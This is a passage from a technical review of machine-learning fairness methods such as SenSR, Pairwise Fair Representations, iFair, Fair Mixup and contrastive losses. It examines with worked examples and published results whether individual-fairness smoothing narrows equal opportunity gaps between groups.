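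On German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants, the tree method reduced the root-mean-square age gap from 0.241 to 0.151 and lost less than a point of balanced accuracy. However, the published figures are compatible with a rise in the gap among applicants who were good credit risks, from about 0.14 to 0.185.

The favourable evidence also comes from fewer experiments than papers. Mukherjee and colleagues, Yurochkin and Sun, and *Individually Fair Gradient Boosting* all copied SenSR's Adult results from the original ten runs. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* provides more informative evidence. It reran SenSR on Adult without race or gender in the model's inputs, and again found that SenSR roughly halved the gender difference.

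These experiments don't test smoothness without knowledge of groups, because SenSR's metric for Adult and COMPAS comes from a model trained to predict protected attributes. SenSR still has a practical advantage over group thresholds because, as Yurochkin and colleagues point out, it needs those attributes only to learn the metric, and only for some of the people.

### The proposal for banks

*Black Loans Matter*, by researchers at IBM and the bank Wells Fargo, argues that this advantage matters in lending. American banks generally keep the staff who develop models apart from the staff who check them for discrimination, and developers are not allowed to see protected attributes. These rules make it hard to train directly for equal opportunity. The paper proposes that the risk department learn the metric, using race or an estimate of it, and give only the metric to the developers, who then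 train with SenSR.

Its main argument against relying on group measures alone is that they can hide unequal treatment of subgroups. Suppose a bank accepts 80% of Black applicants from wealthy areas and 20% of those from elsewhere, while accepting 60% of white applicants from wealthy areas and 40% of those from elsewhere. If half of each racial group comes from wealthy areas, both groups have an acceptance rate of 50%. If all the applicants are creditworthy, the bank also satisfies equal opportunity, yet it treats Black and white applicants from the same kind of area differently. A metric that ignores race and its proxies would reveal this difference.

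The argument is a good reason to measure more than the gap, but a weaker reason to expect smoothness to close it. *Black Loans Matter* acknowledges that individual fairness does not generally imply group fairness, and relies on the group information in the metric to connect the two. Its only experimental evidence is the same Adult results, in which adversarial debiasing narrowed the gender gap but lowered spouse consistency, while SenSR improved both. The paper concludes from these results that individual fairness is effective for satisfying legal requirements on groups, but census incomes are limited evidence for that claim. The COMPAS results suggest that a bank would have to check the gap on its own loans.

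### Images and language models

Recent work has extended the idea to image classifiers, whose inputs are harder to compare. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) tests SenSeI, the face method LASSI and ordinary training. It measures on the same models both how predictions change between a photograph and an edited copy and how far the groups are from equalized odds, which is the right design for separating consistency from the gap between groups. It also includes a method that, like counterfactual logit pairing, trains on each photograph together with its edited copy.

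*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) varies the demographic details in a language model's prompt and keeps everything else the same. Requiring identical answers would be too strict for open-ended text, so the paper requires only similar behaviour on whatever matters to the task. Its practical stand-in for that behaviour is a reward model, which rates an answer's quality with a single number. The paper argues that standard reward models and reinforcement learning don't enforce this invariance by themselves, and proposes training objectives that do.

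When a language model is used as a classifier, for instance to sort job applications, this condition compares an application with a copy in which the stated gender has been edited. It would stop the model from reacting to the stated gender, but, as with the biographies, any difference in acceptance rates that comes from the rest of the text would remain.

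## What happened when people or rankings decided who counts as similar?

SenSR and related methods estimate from data which differences between people to ignore. A developer can instead ask someone who knows the field which people deserve the same outcome. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) introduced Pairwise Fair Representations (PFR), a method that uses such answers. PFR's objective doesn't include error rates, but in three tests it made them nearly equal across groups, about as well as the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, which is designed to equalize them. This was largely because the chosen pairs joined people from different groups.

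### A graph of equally deserving people

Dwork and colleagues wanted experts to state the distance between two people. Lahoti and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this, but think people can often say whether two people deserve the same outcome. Each "yes" becomes a link in a fairness graph. If the judges rate people on a scale, everyone with the same rating is linked, whatever their group.

Successful researchers in programming languages tend to have fewer citations than successful researchers in machine learning, so a recruiter may struggle to compare candidates across the two fields but can still rank them within each one. PFR then cuts each ranking into equal slices, such as tenths, and builds a graph that links each person only to people in the same slice of the other group.

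The judges need to see only a sample of the training data. The finished encoder works from features, so new applicants need no judgement.

### From links to representations

PFR combines the fairness graph with a data graph, which links each person to their nearest neighbours on features other than the protected attribute. Write W^F and W^X for the weights of the links in the two graphs, with 0 for pairs that have no link. PFR looks for representations that minimize

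$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{i,j} W^X_{ij}\,\|z_i-z_j\|^2 \;+\; \gamma\sum_{i,j} W^F_{ij}\,\|z_i-z_j\|^2.$$

The data term preserves information by keeping neighbours close, and the fairness term draws equally deserving people together. The developer balances the two terms by setting γ to a value between 0 and 1.

The encoder is linear, z = Vᵀx, so each column of V is a direction in feature space. For either graph, let D be the diagonal matrix of each person's total link weight. The matrix L = D − W is called the graph Laplacian. If X holds one person's features per column, expanding the squares gives

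$$\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,\|z_i-z_j\|^2 = 2\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(V^\top X L X^\top V\right).$$

The D part of L collects each person's squared length, once for every unit of link weight, and the W part collects the cross terms. PFR therefore has to minimize tr(VᵀMV), where

$$M = X\big((1-\gamma)L^X+\gamma L^F\big)X^\top.$$

If the columns of V must have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other, the best columns are the eigenvectors of M with the smallest eigenvalues, which are the directions along which linked people differ least.

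Take four college applicants, where group A can afford coaching that raises its supplementary scores.

| Applicant | Academic score | Supplementary score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, group A | 1 | 2 |
| Weak, group A | −1 | 2 |
| Strong, group B | 1 | −2 |
| Weak, group B | −1 | −2 |

Each applicant's nearest neighbour is the other member of their own group. The fairness graph links strong with strong and weak with weak. If every link has a weight of 1,

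$$M=\begin{pmatrix} 8(1-\gamma) & 0\\ 0 & 32\gamma\end{pmatrix},$$

and the eigenvalues are the two diagonal entries. Suppose the representation has room for one number. When γ is above 0.2, PFR keeps the academic score, so the two strong applicants have the same representation and any head must treat them alike. When γ is below 0.2, it keeps the supplementary score, which here reveals only the applicant's group.

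Without the constraint on V, the best solution would be V = 0, which puts everybody at the same point and makes the loss zero. The constraint also stops the encoder from shrinking all distances by simply dividing every representation by 100. But it doesn't guarantee that people stay spread out. A feature that hardly varies has a small eigenvalue whatever it measures, so PFR tends to keep it unless the developer rescales the features first.

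### Three tests

In each test, a logistic regression made decisions from the learned representations, and Lahoti and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs.

| | Simulated admissions | Crime and Communities | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 applicants | 1,993 American communities | 8,803 offenders |
| Groups | Privileged, disadvantaged | Majority-white, other | Other, African-American |
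| Label 1 means | Able to finish graduate school | Violent | Rearrested |
| Share with label 1 | 0.51, 0.48 | 0.35, 0.86 | 0.41, 0.55 |
| Source of links | Separate model for each group | Residents' ratings | Risk deciles within each group |
| Error rate for equal opportunity | False-negative | False-positive | False-positive |

Label 1 is the bad outcome in the last two datasets, so equal opportunity there requires equal false-positive rates.

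In the simulation, the privileged group's supplementary scores were one standard deviation higher, but its members were no more likely to be able to finish. An applicant counted as able if their academic and supplementary scores added up to at least 1 in the privileged group, or at least 0 in the other. Two logistic regressions, one per group, stood in for the judges and in effect had access to the correct answers. Out of 5,538 random pairs, the simulation linked those in which the predictions for both applicants fell in the same quantile.

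PFR had the lowest and most balanced error rates in the version with few features. AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen qualified person scores above a randomly chosen unqualified one, was also higher with PFR than with the original features. Training with the links had led the encoder to correct for inflated scores.

The groups were separate in the original data but mixed in PFR's two-dimensional representation. Under PFR's constraint, a linear map from the two performance scores alone to two dimensions can only rotate or reflect them, which would have kept the groups apart. The only other feature in the dataset was group membership, so the encoder apparently needed to know each applicant's group to mix them. Used this way, PFR needs the same information at decision time as group thresholds do.

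For Crime and Communities, the links came from residents' one-to-five-star safety ratings of about 1,500 of the communities on the website Niche. PFR produced nearly equal error rates and labelled nearly equal shares of the two groups as violent. Lahoti and colleagues present these rates in bar charts without values.

Gaps that small in both the share labelled violent and the error rates would mean the classifier was poor, because the groups' true shares of violent communities differ by 0.51. If the shares labelled violent differed by 0.05 and neither error rate differed by more than 0.05, the bound in *The Pokémon Theorem* implies that the true-positive rate could exceed the false-positive rate by at most 0.2 in either group. A classifier that correctly labelled 60% of a group's violent communities would then mislabel at least 40% of its peaceful ones. The AUC was indeed lower with PFR than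 with the original features.

For COMPAS, Lahoti and colleagues ranked African-Americans and everyone else separately by the tool's own risk deciles, then linked people with the same rank across the two groups. Error rates were again nearly equal between the groups, and AUC was similar to that of the other representation methods.

### The same judgements as extra features

Those other methods were iFair and LFR. Both describe a person as a weighted average of a few prototypes, with more weight on the prototypes closest to that person. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *iFair*, train the prototypes to minimize

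$$\lambda\sum_i \|x_i-\tilde x_i\|^2+\mu\sum_{i,j}\big(d(\tilde x_i,\tilde x_j)-d(x_i^*,x_j^*)\big)^2,$$

where x̃ is the new representation and x\* is the original record without protected attributes. The λ term preserves the data and the μ term preserves distances between people. LFR, which Zemel and others proposed in 2013, weighs accuracy, data preservation and demographic parity against each other.

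Neither method can use a fairness graph directly, so Lahoti and colleagues added the links, ratings or ranks to the training data as extra features. This was of limited help because there were no judgements for people in the test set, so a model that had learned to rely on those features had to make predictions without them.

In the simulation, both methods mixed the two groups overall, but only PFR put the qualified members of one group close to those of the other. In the version with 203 features, LFR's error rates were well balanced only because it accepted almost everyone, and its AUC was about 0.55.

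The COMPAS result bears most directly on smoothness. PFR and the other two methods gave linked people the same decision about equally often, but the groups' error rates were much closer under PFR. The gap between groups also depends on which group is favoured when linked people get different decisions. If 30% of the links join people with different decisions, the groups' acceptance rates can be equal if those decisions favour each group equally often, or 0.3 apart if they all favour the same group.

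The earlier tests of iFair show the same thing. Lahoti and colleagues measured the equal opportunity gap and consistency, which is how often a person gets the same decision as their ten nearest neighbours. They tuned each method for a balance of AUC and consistency. iFair-a and iFair-b differ only in their initial training weights, with iFair-b starting with almost no weight on protected attributes. The published figures use 1 for equal rates, so the gaps below are 1 minus those figures.

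| Method | Adult: AUC | Adult: consistency | Adult: gender gap | German Credit: AUC | German Credit: consistency | German Credit: age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| LFR | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| iFair-a | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| iFair-b | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.03 |

On Adult, the most consistent model had by far the largest gap in true-positive rates, and the two versions of iFair had almost the same consistency but gaps of 0.07 and 0.22. On German Credit, iFair narrowed the gap, but its AUC was not far above 0.5, which is what guessing would give. Each figure is the best of three runs, so small differences mean little.

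When the developers tuned iFair-b for consistency alone, its consistency on Adult reached 0.99 and the gap was only 0.02. But its AUC was 0.52 and its accuracy was 76%, about what a model gets by predicting that nobody has a high income.

### What linking equal ranks assumes

In PFR's results, error rates became more equal when the method gave similar representations to people from different groups whom someone had judged equally deserving. This doesn't establish that smoothness in general narrows the gap. Linking people who hold equal ranks within their groups applies such a judgment to whole groups. It assumes that the lowest-risk tenth of one group is as safe as the lowest-risk tenth of the other, which is the "we're all equal" view that Friedler and colleagues describe. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that the COMPAS graph links people regardless of their true risk.

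The assumption was true by design in the simulation, but it is false in the COMPAS records, because 59% of the other offenders and 45% of the African-Americans were not rearrested. If the deciles had ranked everybody perfectly, a model that released the safest half of each group would satisfy every link. It would release all the African-Americans who were not going to be rearrested, but only 50 out of every 59 such people in the other group, which is an equal opportunity gap of 0.15.

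Following the graph exactly therefore leads to demographic parity. The error rates were still nearly equal on COMPAS, probably because the base rates are fairly close and rearrest is hard to predict. If the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by 0.3 in both groups, and the base rates differ by 0.14, equal acceptance rates allow gaps of only 0.14 × 0.3, or about 0.04, in both error rates. With better predictions or more unequal base rates, the same graph could leave a wide gap.

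Lahoti and colleagues suggest that past discrimination in the labels is one reason the graph and the labels disagree. If so, equal error rates calculated from those labels are weak evidence that the method is fair.

Because of this disagreement, the overall AUC fell by a few percentage points as γ rose on the two real datasets. It fell slightly for the better-off group but rose for the protected one, so the change was not purely levelling down. In the simulation, where the graph agreed with the labels, AUC rose for both groups. On Crime and Communities, following the residents' ratings also made communities with similar features less likely to get the same decision.

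Lahoti and colleagues warn that the ratings may bias the graph in favour of African-American neighbourhoods, because people tend to think well of the place where they live. In *Operationalizing Fairness for Responsible Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes PFR, Lahoti (2021) adds that the method assumes the judges agree with each other, and she leaves disagreement to later work.

PFR didn't need many judgements. In the simulation, it reached an AUC of 95% with 600 of the 360,000 possible pairs. On Crime and Communities, it gave linked communities the same decision 59% of the time with ratings for 10% of the training data, compared with 68% with all the ratings.

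### Spreading a few judgements over a network

In *FairExpand*, Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025) start with far fewer links and try to infer the rest. Their method trains a graph neural network with a penalty on the squared distance between people known to be similar. An auxiliary network then predicts which other pairs are similar and adds the most likely ones to the known pairs. A fifth of the additions are random pairs, so the penalty also reaches people with no known links. The two steps alternate for 15 rounds.

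One test used Coauthor, an academic network with 18,333 members in 15 classes, and began with 50 known pairs. "Bias" is the sum of squared distances between members' outputs, weighted by how similar the members are.

| Method | F1 | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network, no penalty | 0.92 | 32,624 |
| Penalty on known pairs only | 0.88 | 8,021 |
| FairExpand | 0.78 | 2,780 |
| PFR | 0.46 | 21 |

PFR cut the F1 score in half. It was at a disadvantage because it does not use the network's own links, but the result shows how much useful information the encoder can discard when it has little guidance.

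The bias column should be read with caution because the measure depends on the scale of the outputs. Shrinking every difference between outputs to a tenth would cut the bias by 99% without changing anyone's predicted class. Salganik and colleagues rank methods by a balance score, weighted 70% on the F1 score preserved and 30% on the bias removed. FairExpand scores 0.84 on Coauthor, while the ordinary network would score 0.997 if its outputs were shrunk this way.

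Some of FairExpand's improvement may be shrinkage of this kind, because random pairs pull together people who have no particular reason to be close. Adding these pairs reduced the bias from 5,141 to 2,780 and the F1 score from 0.82 to 0.78.

In these tests, Salganik and colleagues simulated an expert instead of having people judge similarity. They compared members' features and sampled from the pairs above a cut-off. They did not report whether there was a gap between protected groups, so the experiment provides no evidence about equal opportunity.

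*Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that few studies have examined individual fairness on graphs. Some of this work concerns how to define similarity. *SaGIF* (2025), for example, measures it from both people's features and their positions in the network. Where a dataset records protected groups, researchers could also report the equal opportunity gap with little extra effort, since the survey *Graph Learning* (2025) describes it as calculated on the test set.

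A few methods pursue both individual and group fairness. Salganik and colleagues describe GUIDE, a 2022 method that tries to achieve the same level of individual fairness in every group. This differs from equal opportunity, because a model can treat similar people alike within each group and still accept only members of one group.

*FairProp* constrains the groups' mean representations to be equal while the network smooths by averaging over neighbours, and adds a penalty on the spread within each group. Its guarantee is for demographic parity, because the constraint covers qualified and unqualified people together. A version for equal opportunity would have to equalize the means of qualified people only, so it would need their true labels during training.

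## Does it work better to draw together people with the same true label?

Linking people by their rank within a group pushes a classifier towards demographic parity, which can leave a large equal opportunity gap when base rates differ. A developer can instead treat people from different groups as similar if they have the same true label. This brings the representations of qualified people in each group closer together, which lowers the upper limit on the gap between their average scores. Methods that do this have narrowed the differences between groups in several tests, but penalizing the gap directly has often worked about as well.

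### The cost of aligning whole groups

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a limit on how accurate a classifier can be if it accepts the same share of each group. A lender that accepts more people than are qualified must accept some unqualified ones, and a lender that accepts fewer must reject some qualified ones. A group's error rate is therefore at least the difference between its acceptance rate and its base rate. If both groups have acceptance rate r, then

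$$\text{Err}_A+\text{Err}_B \;\ge\; |r-\pi_A|+|r-\pi_B| \;\ge\; |\pi_A-\pi_B|.$$

For the example lender, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.3, even if the lender can predict repayment perfectly.

The limit doesn't determine the equal opportunity gap. Suppose the lender ranks everyone perfectly and accepts the top half of each group. It makes no mistakes in group A and 300 bad loans in group B, and both true-positive rates are 1, so the gap is 0. If it accepts the top fifth of each group instead, the gap is 0.6, as in the earlier example of ranks within groups. The two groups' error rates add up to 0.3 in both cases.

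If acceptance rates are only roughly equal, the limit falls by the remaining difference between them. Zhao and Gordon tested this on the Adult dataset, where the base rates of 0.310 and 0.113 put the limit at 0.197 under exact parity. They trained an encoder against an adversary trained to predict gender from the representation, and gave the adversary increasing weight.

| Weight on the adversary | Difference in acceptance rates | Lowest possible summed error | Actual summed error |
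|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.008 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.084 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.165 | 0.295 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.169 | 0.360 |

Moving most of the way to parity added only 0.02 to the summed error, because the original model's error was already far above the limit. The last step added 0.065 and barely changed the acceptance rates. The limit would matter more for a model that predicted income well.

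### One adversary for each label

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, replace the single adversary with two. One tries to tell the groups apart among qualified people and the other among unqualified people. With encoder e, head h and adversaries k₁ and k₀, the objective is

$$\min_{e,h}\ \max_{k_0,k_1}\ \text{BER}\big(h(e(X)),Y\big)-\lambda\Big[\text{BER}_{Y=0}\big(k_0(e(X)),A\big)+\text{BER}_{Y=1}\big(k_1(e(X)),A\big)\Big].$$

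BER is the balanced error rate, the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. An adversary that can only guess has a BER of 1. If neither adversary can get a BER below 1, the groups have the same distribution of representations within each label, and every head satisfies equalized odds. For equal opportunity alone, only k₁ has to meet this condition.

Hiding group membership only partly from an adversary still limits the gap. Any decision rule can be turned into an adversary that guesses "group A" for everyone the rule accepts. Among qualified people, this adversary's BER is 1 − (TPR_A − TPR_B). So if the best possible adversary has a BER of 0.9, no head can have an equal opportunity gap above 0.1, at any threshold. The Wasserstein bound does not directly limit decisions in this way. If every qualified person in A had a representation of 0.501 and every one in B had 0.499, the distance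 would be tiny, but an adversary could separate them perfectly.

Aligning the groups within each label also removes the conflict with accuracy, because the acceptance rates can differ and a perfect predictor is allowed again. If the example lender had equalized odds with TPR − FPR = 0.6, its acceptance rates would differ by 0.18, and the lower bound on summed error would fall from 0.3 to 0.12.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Adult with gender and on COMPAS with race. They plot the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates, but give no values. On Adult, all three methods that used the label made this gap small, including an earlier method with one adversary. The full method also reduced the difference in error rates between men and women from around 0.12 to almost zero. But it was less accurate, partly because the balanced error rate gives the 25% of people with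 high incomes as much total weight as the other 75%. On COMPAS, where the two labels are about equally common, the full method lost less accuracy than the other fair methods.

### Mixing pairs of people

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness via Representation Neutralization*, leave the encoder alone and change only the head. They first train an ordinary model. They then pair each person with someone who has the same label but belongs to the other group, average the two representations, and retrain the head on the averages. Its target is the average of the ordinary model's two predictions, softened so that they are less confident. If c is the head, z₁ and z₂ are the representations and p₁ and p₂ the softened predictions, the loss is

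$$\Big(c\big(\tfrac{z_1+z_2}{2}\big)-\tfrac{p_1+p_2}{2}\Big)^2+\alpha\sum_{\lambda}\Big|c\big(\lambda z_1+(1-\lambda)z_2\big)-c\big(\tfrac{z_1+z_2}{2}\big)\Big|,$$

where λ takes values from 0.6 to 0.9.

Suppose the first coordinate of a representation tracks creditworthiness and the second tracks group. A qualified person in A is at (0.8, 1) and one in B is at (0.6, −1), so their average is (0.7, 0). If every pair averages to 0 on the second coordinate, the head learns nothing from that coordinate, but it could still use it when applied to real applicants. The second term of the loss prevents this. At λ = 0.9, the mixed person is at (0.78, 0.8), which differs from the average by 0.08 on the first coordinate and 0.8 on the second, so the penalty falls mainly on the head's use of group.

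The method doesn't need recorded group membership. Du and colleagues deliberately train another model to be biased, and guess that the people it confidently gives the favourable label belong to the advantaged group. They tested this on MEPS, an American survey of medical spending, where they predicted who would use a lot of medical care and compared white and non-white people. The difference in the table is the absolute value of the true-positive difference plus the false-positive difference.

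| Version | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.2% | 0.210 |
| Mixing, random groups | 85.6% | 0.163 |
| Mixing, guessed groups | 83.9% | 0.099 |
| Mixing, guessed groups, last layer only | 83.7% | 0.076 |
| Mixing, on an encoder trained with a direct penalty | 83.4% | 0.049 |

The sum doesn't show the equal opportunity gap separately, and differences in opposite directions could cancel out. Still, halving the sum while losing 2.3 points of accuracy is a substantial effect. With random groups, the reduction was about 40% as large. Du and colleagues attribute this to random pairs that happen to join people from different groups. The softened targets and the general smoothing may also have helped.

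These results complicate the claim about similar representations. The encoder didn't change, so the representations of qualified people from different groups are exactly as far apart as before. The difference in true-positive rates narrowed because the head stopped using some of what separates them. Across the three datasets that Du and colleagues tested, training with a direct penalty on this difference did about as well as mixing with the true groups.

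### Smoothing the path between groups

Chuang and Mroueh (2021), in *Fair Mixup*, also mix people from different groups, but they penalize how the average score changes as the mixture shifts from one group to the other. For qualified people, let

$$\mu(t)=\mathbb{E}\big[s\big(t\,x_A+(1-t)\,x_B\big)\big],$$

where x_A and x_B are randomly chosen qualified members of the two groups and s is the score. As t goes from 0 to 1, the average score moves from group B's to group A's. The penalty is the total distance it travels:

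$$R=\int_0^1\big|\mu'(t)\big|\,dt\;\ge\;|\mu(1)-\mu(0)|.$$

If the average score starts at 0.6, rises to 0.9 for half-and-half mixtures and ends at 0.7, the gap in average scores is 0.1, but R is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The full version adds the same penalty for unqualified people. Another version mixes representations instead of raw features, which makes more sense for photographs.

Fair Mixup penalizes the whole path because a gap that is small in the training data may be larger in new data. On Adult, a direct penalty on the gap in average scores beat Fair Mixup on the training data but not on the test data. For equalized odds, though, Fair Mixup's advantage on the test data was slight. Its advantage was clearer on CelebA, where the groups were men and women and the model classified faces as attractive, smiling or wavy-haired, and on 22,835 online comments that mentioned Black or Asian people.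 Chuang and Mroueh present all these comparisons as curves of average precision against the gap, so there is no single before-and-after figure.

Equal average scores can hide a gap in decisions, so the Adult test was repeated with yes-or-no decisions and the gaps averaged over nine thresholds. Fair Mixup and the direct penalty then performed similarly on equalized odds, with Fair Mixup ahead only where the gap was small.

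*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) tested the components of Fair Mixup separately. It measured multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated in many overlapping groups. Training on mixed examples helped, but the penalty on differences between pairs of groups made results worse, as did balancing the training data by group. Ordinary mixup, which blends people's data without regard to group, consistently improved fairness. Because equal opportunity can conflict with calibration, these results don't show that the penalty fails to do what it was designed to do. They do suggest that some of Fair Mixup's benefit comes from the extra training examples.

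### Contrastive losses

Contrastive learning trains an encoder on comparisons, pulling some pairs together and pushing others apart. Chi, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification*, combine two losses of this kind. For person i, the first is

$$-\frac{1}{N_{y_i}-1}\sum_{j\ne i,\;y_j=y_i}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)},$$

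where N is the number of examples in the batch with the same label as i, and τ controls how sharply the loss favours the closest pairs. It falls as people with the same label move closer together, whatever their group, and as people with different labels move apart.

The second loss compares each text only with others that share both its label and its group. It pulls the text towards a slightly altered copy of itself and pushes it away from the others. For example, the first loss draws a female surgeon's biography towards all surgeons' biographies, while the second pushes it away from those of other female surgeons. The biography therefore tends to end up among those of male surgeons.

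Chi and colleagues justify the combination with information theory. If the original and the altered copy have nearly the same representation, the information that a representation Z carries about group among people with the same label is approximately

$$I(Z;A\mid Y)\approx I(Z';Z\mid Y)-I(Z';Z\mid A,Y),$$

where Z′ represents the altered copy. The first loss is meant to lower the first term on the right, and the second loss to raise the other.

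Tests of the contrastive method used BERT on the occupation data from *Bias in Bios* and on toxic comments that did or didn't mention a racial identity. Unfairness was measured as the sum of the differences between groups in true-positive and false-positive rates. Giving the second loss more weight shrank these differences but lowered the F1 score. The best version trained the encoder first and the head afterwards. It clearly beat adversarial training, but on the biographies it only matched null-space projection. That method repeatedly deletes the directions that best predict group, and here it did so within each label. On the comments, projection did better when F1 was between 0.62 and 0.64, and the contrastive method did better at around 0.58.

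### Hiding group membership is not enough

Many of these methods assume that decisions will be more equal if a representation reveals less about group membership. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) tested this on tweets and biographies in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* They compared the gap in true-positive rates with leakage, which is how well an attacker can predict a person's group from the classifier's hidden layer. The methods included null-space projection, adversaries, penalties on the gap itself, and a model that explicitly used group membership to make its predictions. Their own contrastive methods hid group membership best, but they found no correlation between leakage and the gap across all the methods.

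Shen and colleagues' earlier tests of loss-difference penalties on tweets also included methods that hide group membership. They report the following averages over ten runs, with the gap in percentage points.

| Method | What it targets | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Accuracy only | 72.1% | 40.2 |
| Null-space projection | Leakage | 72.8% | 36.8 |
| Three adversaries | Leakage | 74.5% | 30.6 |
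| FairBatch | Gap | 75.8% | 15.4 |
| Loss-difference penalty | Gap | 75.0% | 10.8 |

The methods that hide group membership removed at most a quarter of the gap, while those that target it removed more than 60%.

The lending example shows that a representation can leak more about group membership and still have a smaller equal opportunity gap. If the representation contains only the true label, the gap is zero, but an attacker who guesses "group A" for qualified people and "group B" for the rest correctly identifies the group of 1,300 of the 2,000 applicants, or 65%. If it contains only each applicant's rank within their group, the attacker can do no better than 50%, but the gap can still be 0.6.

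In both cases, the attacker measures leakage across qualified and unqualified people together. Among qualified people alone, leakage sets only an upper limit on the gap, by the earlier argument about adversaries. A head that doesn't use the leaked information can have no gap, which is why mixing representations could work with an unchanged encoder.

One result from Shen and colleagues counts against using labels to choose the pairs. They compared a contrastive loss that mixes the groups within each label with one that mixes the groups regardless of label, and they report that the second consistently did better. Part of the reason may be that their tweet test data had equal base rates, so aligning whole groups did not conflict with equal opportunity. Another possible reason is that, with 28 occupations, a training batch may contain few people who share an occupation but differ in gender.

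Research on language models before they are trained for a task has found similar results. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 models and found that bias in their representations did not necessarily correlate with unfairness in later applications. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (2023) also shows that the two can be independent. Shen and colleagues had expected a closer connection in their tests because they measured leakage in the same representations that the classifier used.

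### A guarantee for every head

Some researchers, including Gitiaux and Rangwala, want to guarantee that no classifier built on a shared representation will be unfair. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that nobody can guarantee this for every possible population. The representation's designer needs data from the population it will be used on, and for criteria such as equalized odds, that data must include true labels.

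*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a guarantee that depends on such data. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method returns either an encoder that keeps the groups' acceptance rates within ε of each other, whatever head is used, or the message "No Solution Found".

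The method splits the data in two. It uses the first part to train an encoder and then an adversary that predicts group from the encoder's output. The worst head for demographic parity is also the best predictor of group, so the adversary's predictions serve as the worst case. The method then runs the adversary on the second part, pairs people from the two groups, and computes a confidence interval for the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions. It releases the encoder only if the whole interval lies within ε of zero.

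Suppose the adversary outputs yes for 52% of one group and 48% of the other in a test with 1,000 pairs. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.004 to 0.084, so the encoder passes if ε is 0.1. With 200 pairs, the interval extends to about 0.14, which is above ε, so the method returns no solution.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, with two or three prediction tasks each. Six competing methods either exceeded the chosen tolerance at least 10% of the time or predicted less well.

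The guarantee assumes the best possible adversary. In practice the adversary is a trained network, and if a user finds a better way to predict group membership, the true difference may exceed ε. The guarantee also assumes that new people come from the same population as the test data. The encoder takes group membership as an input, so a lender would need to know each applicant's group, as it does with group thresholds.

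The main guarantee is for demographic parity, but an appendix discusses extending it to equal opportunity and equalized odds. The test for equal opportunity is more demanding because it can compare only qualified people. The example lender has just 200 qualified people in group B, too few to certify a tolerance of 0.1 in the case above even if the test used them all. The result would also hold only for one definition of "qualified", so an encoder certified for people who repay loans could still be unfair to people who would do well in a job.

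### Wrong labels choose the wrong pairs

All the methods that match people by label depend on the labels being right. In the earlier case, loan officers wrongly marked 50 of the 200 creditworthy people in group B as bad risks. If the officers' reasons show up in the applicants' data, the encoder learns to place those 50 people near the unqualified applicants and away from the other creditworthy ones.

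Suppose training works perfectly when judged by the records, so the lender accepts 80% of the people recorded as qualified in each group and 10% of those recorded as unqualified. In group B, it accepts 120 of the 150 creditworthy people recorded as qualified and 5 of the 50 wrongly recorded as unqualified. The recorded gap is zero, but group B's actual true-positive rate is 125 out of 200, or 0.625, compared with 0.8 in group A, though random errors would again do less harm.

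Labels can also be misleading when the decision affects the outcome. A patient who stayed healthy because a doctor treated them may appear in the records as never having been at risk. Zhao and colleagues warn that fairness corrections based on such labels can do harm, and say that their method would need to match people by what would have happened under a given decision instead. Nobody observes that outcome for everyone, so a developer would have to estimate it before choosing whom to draw together.
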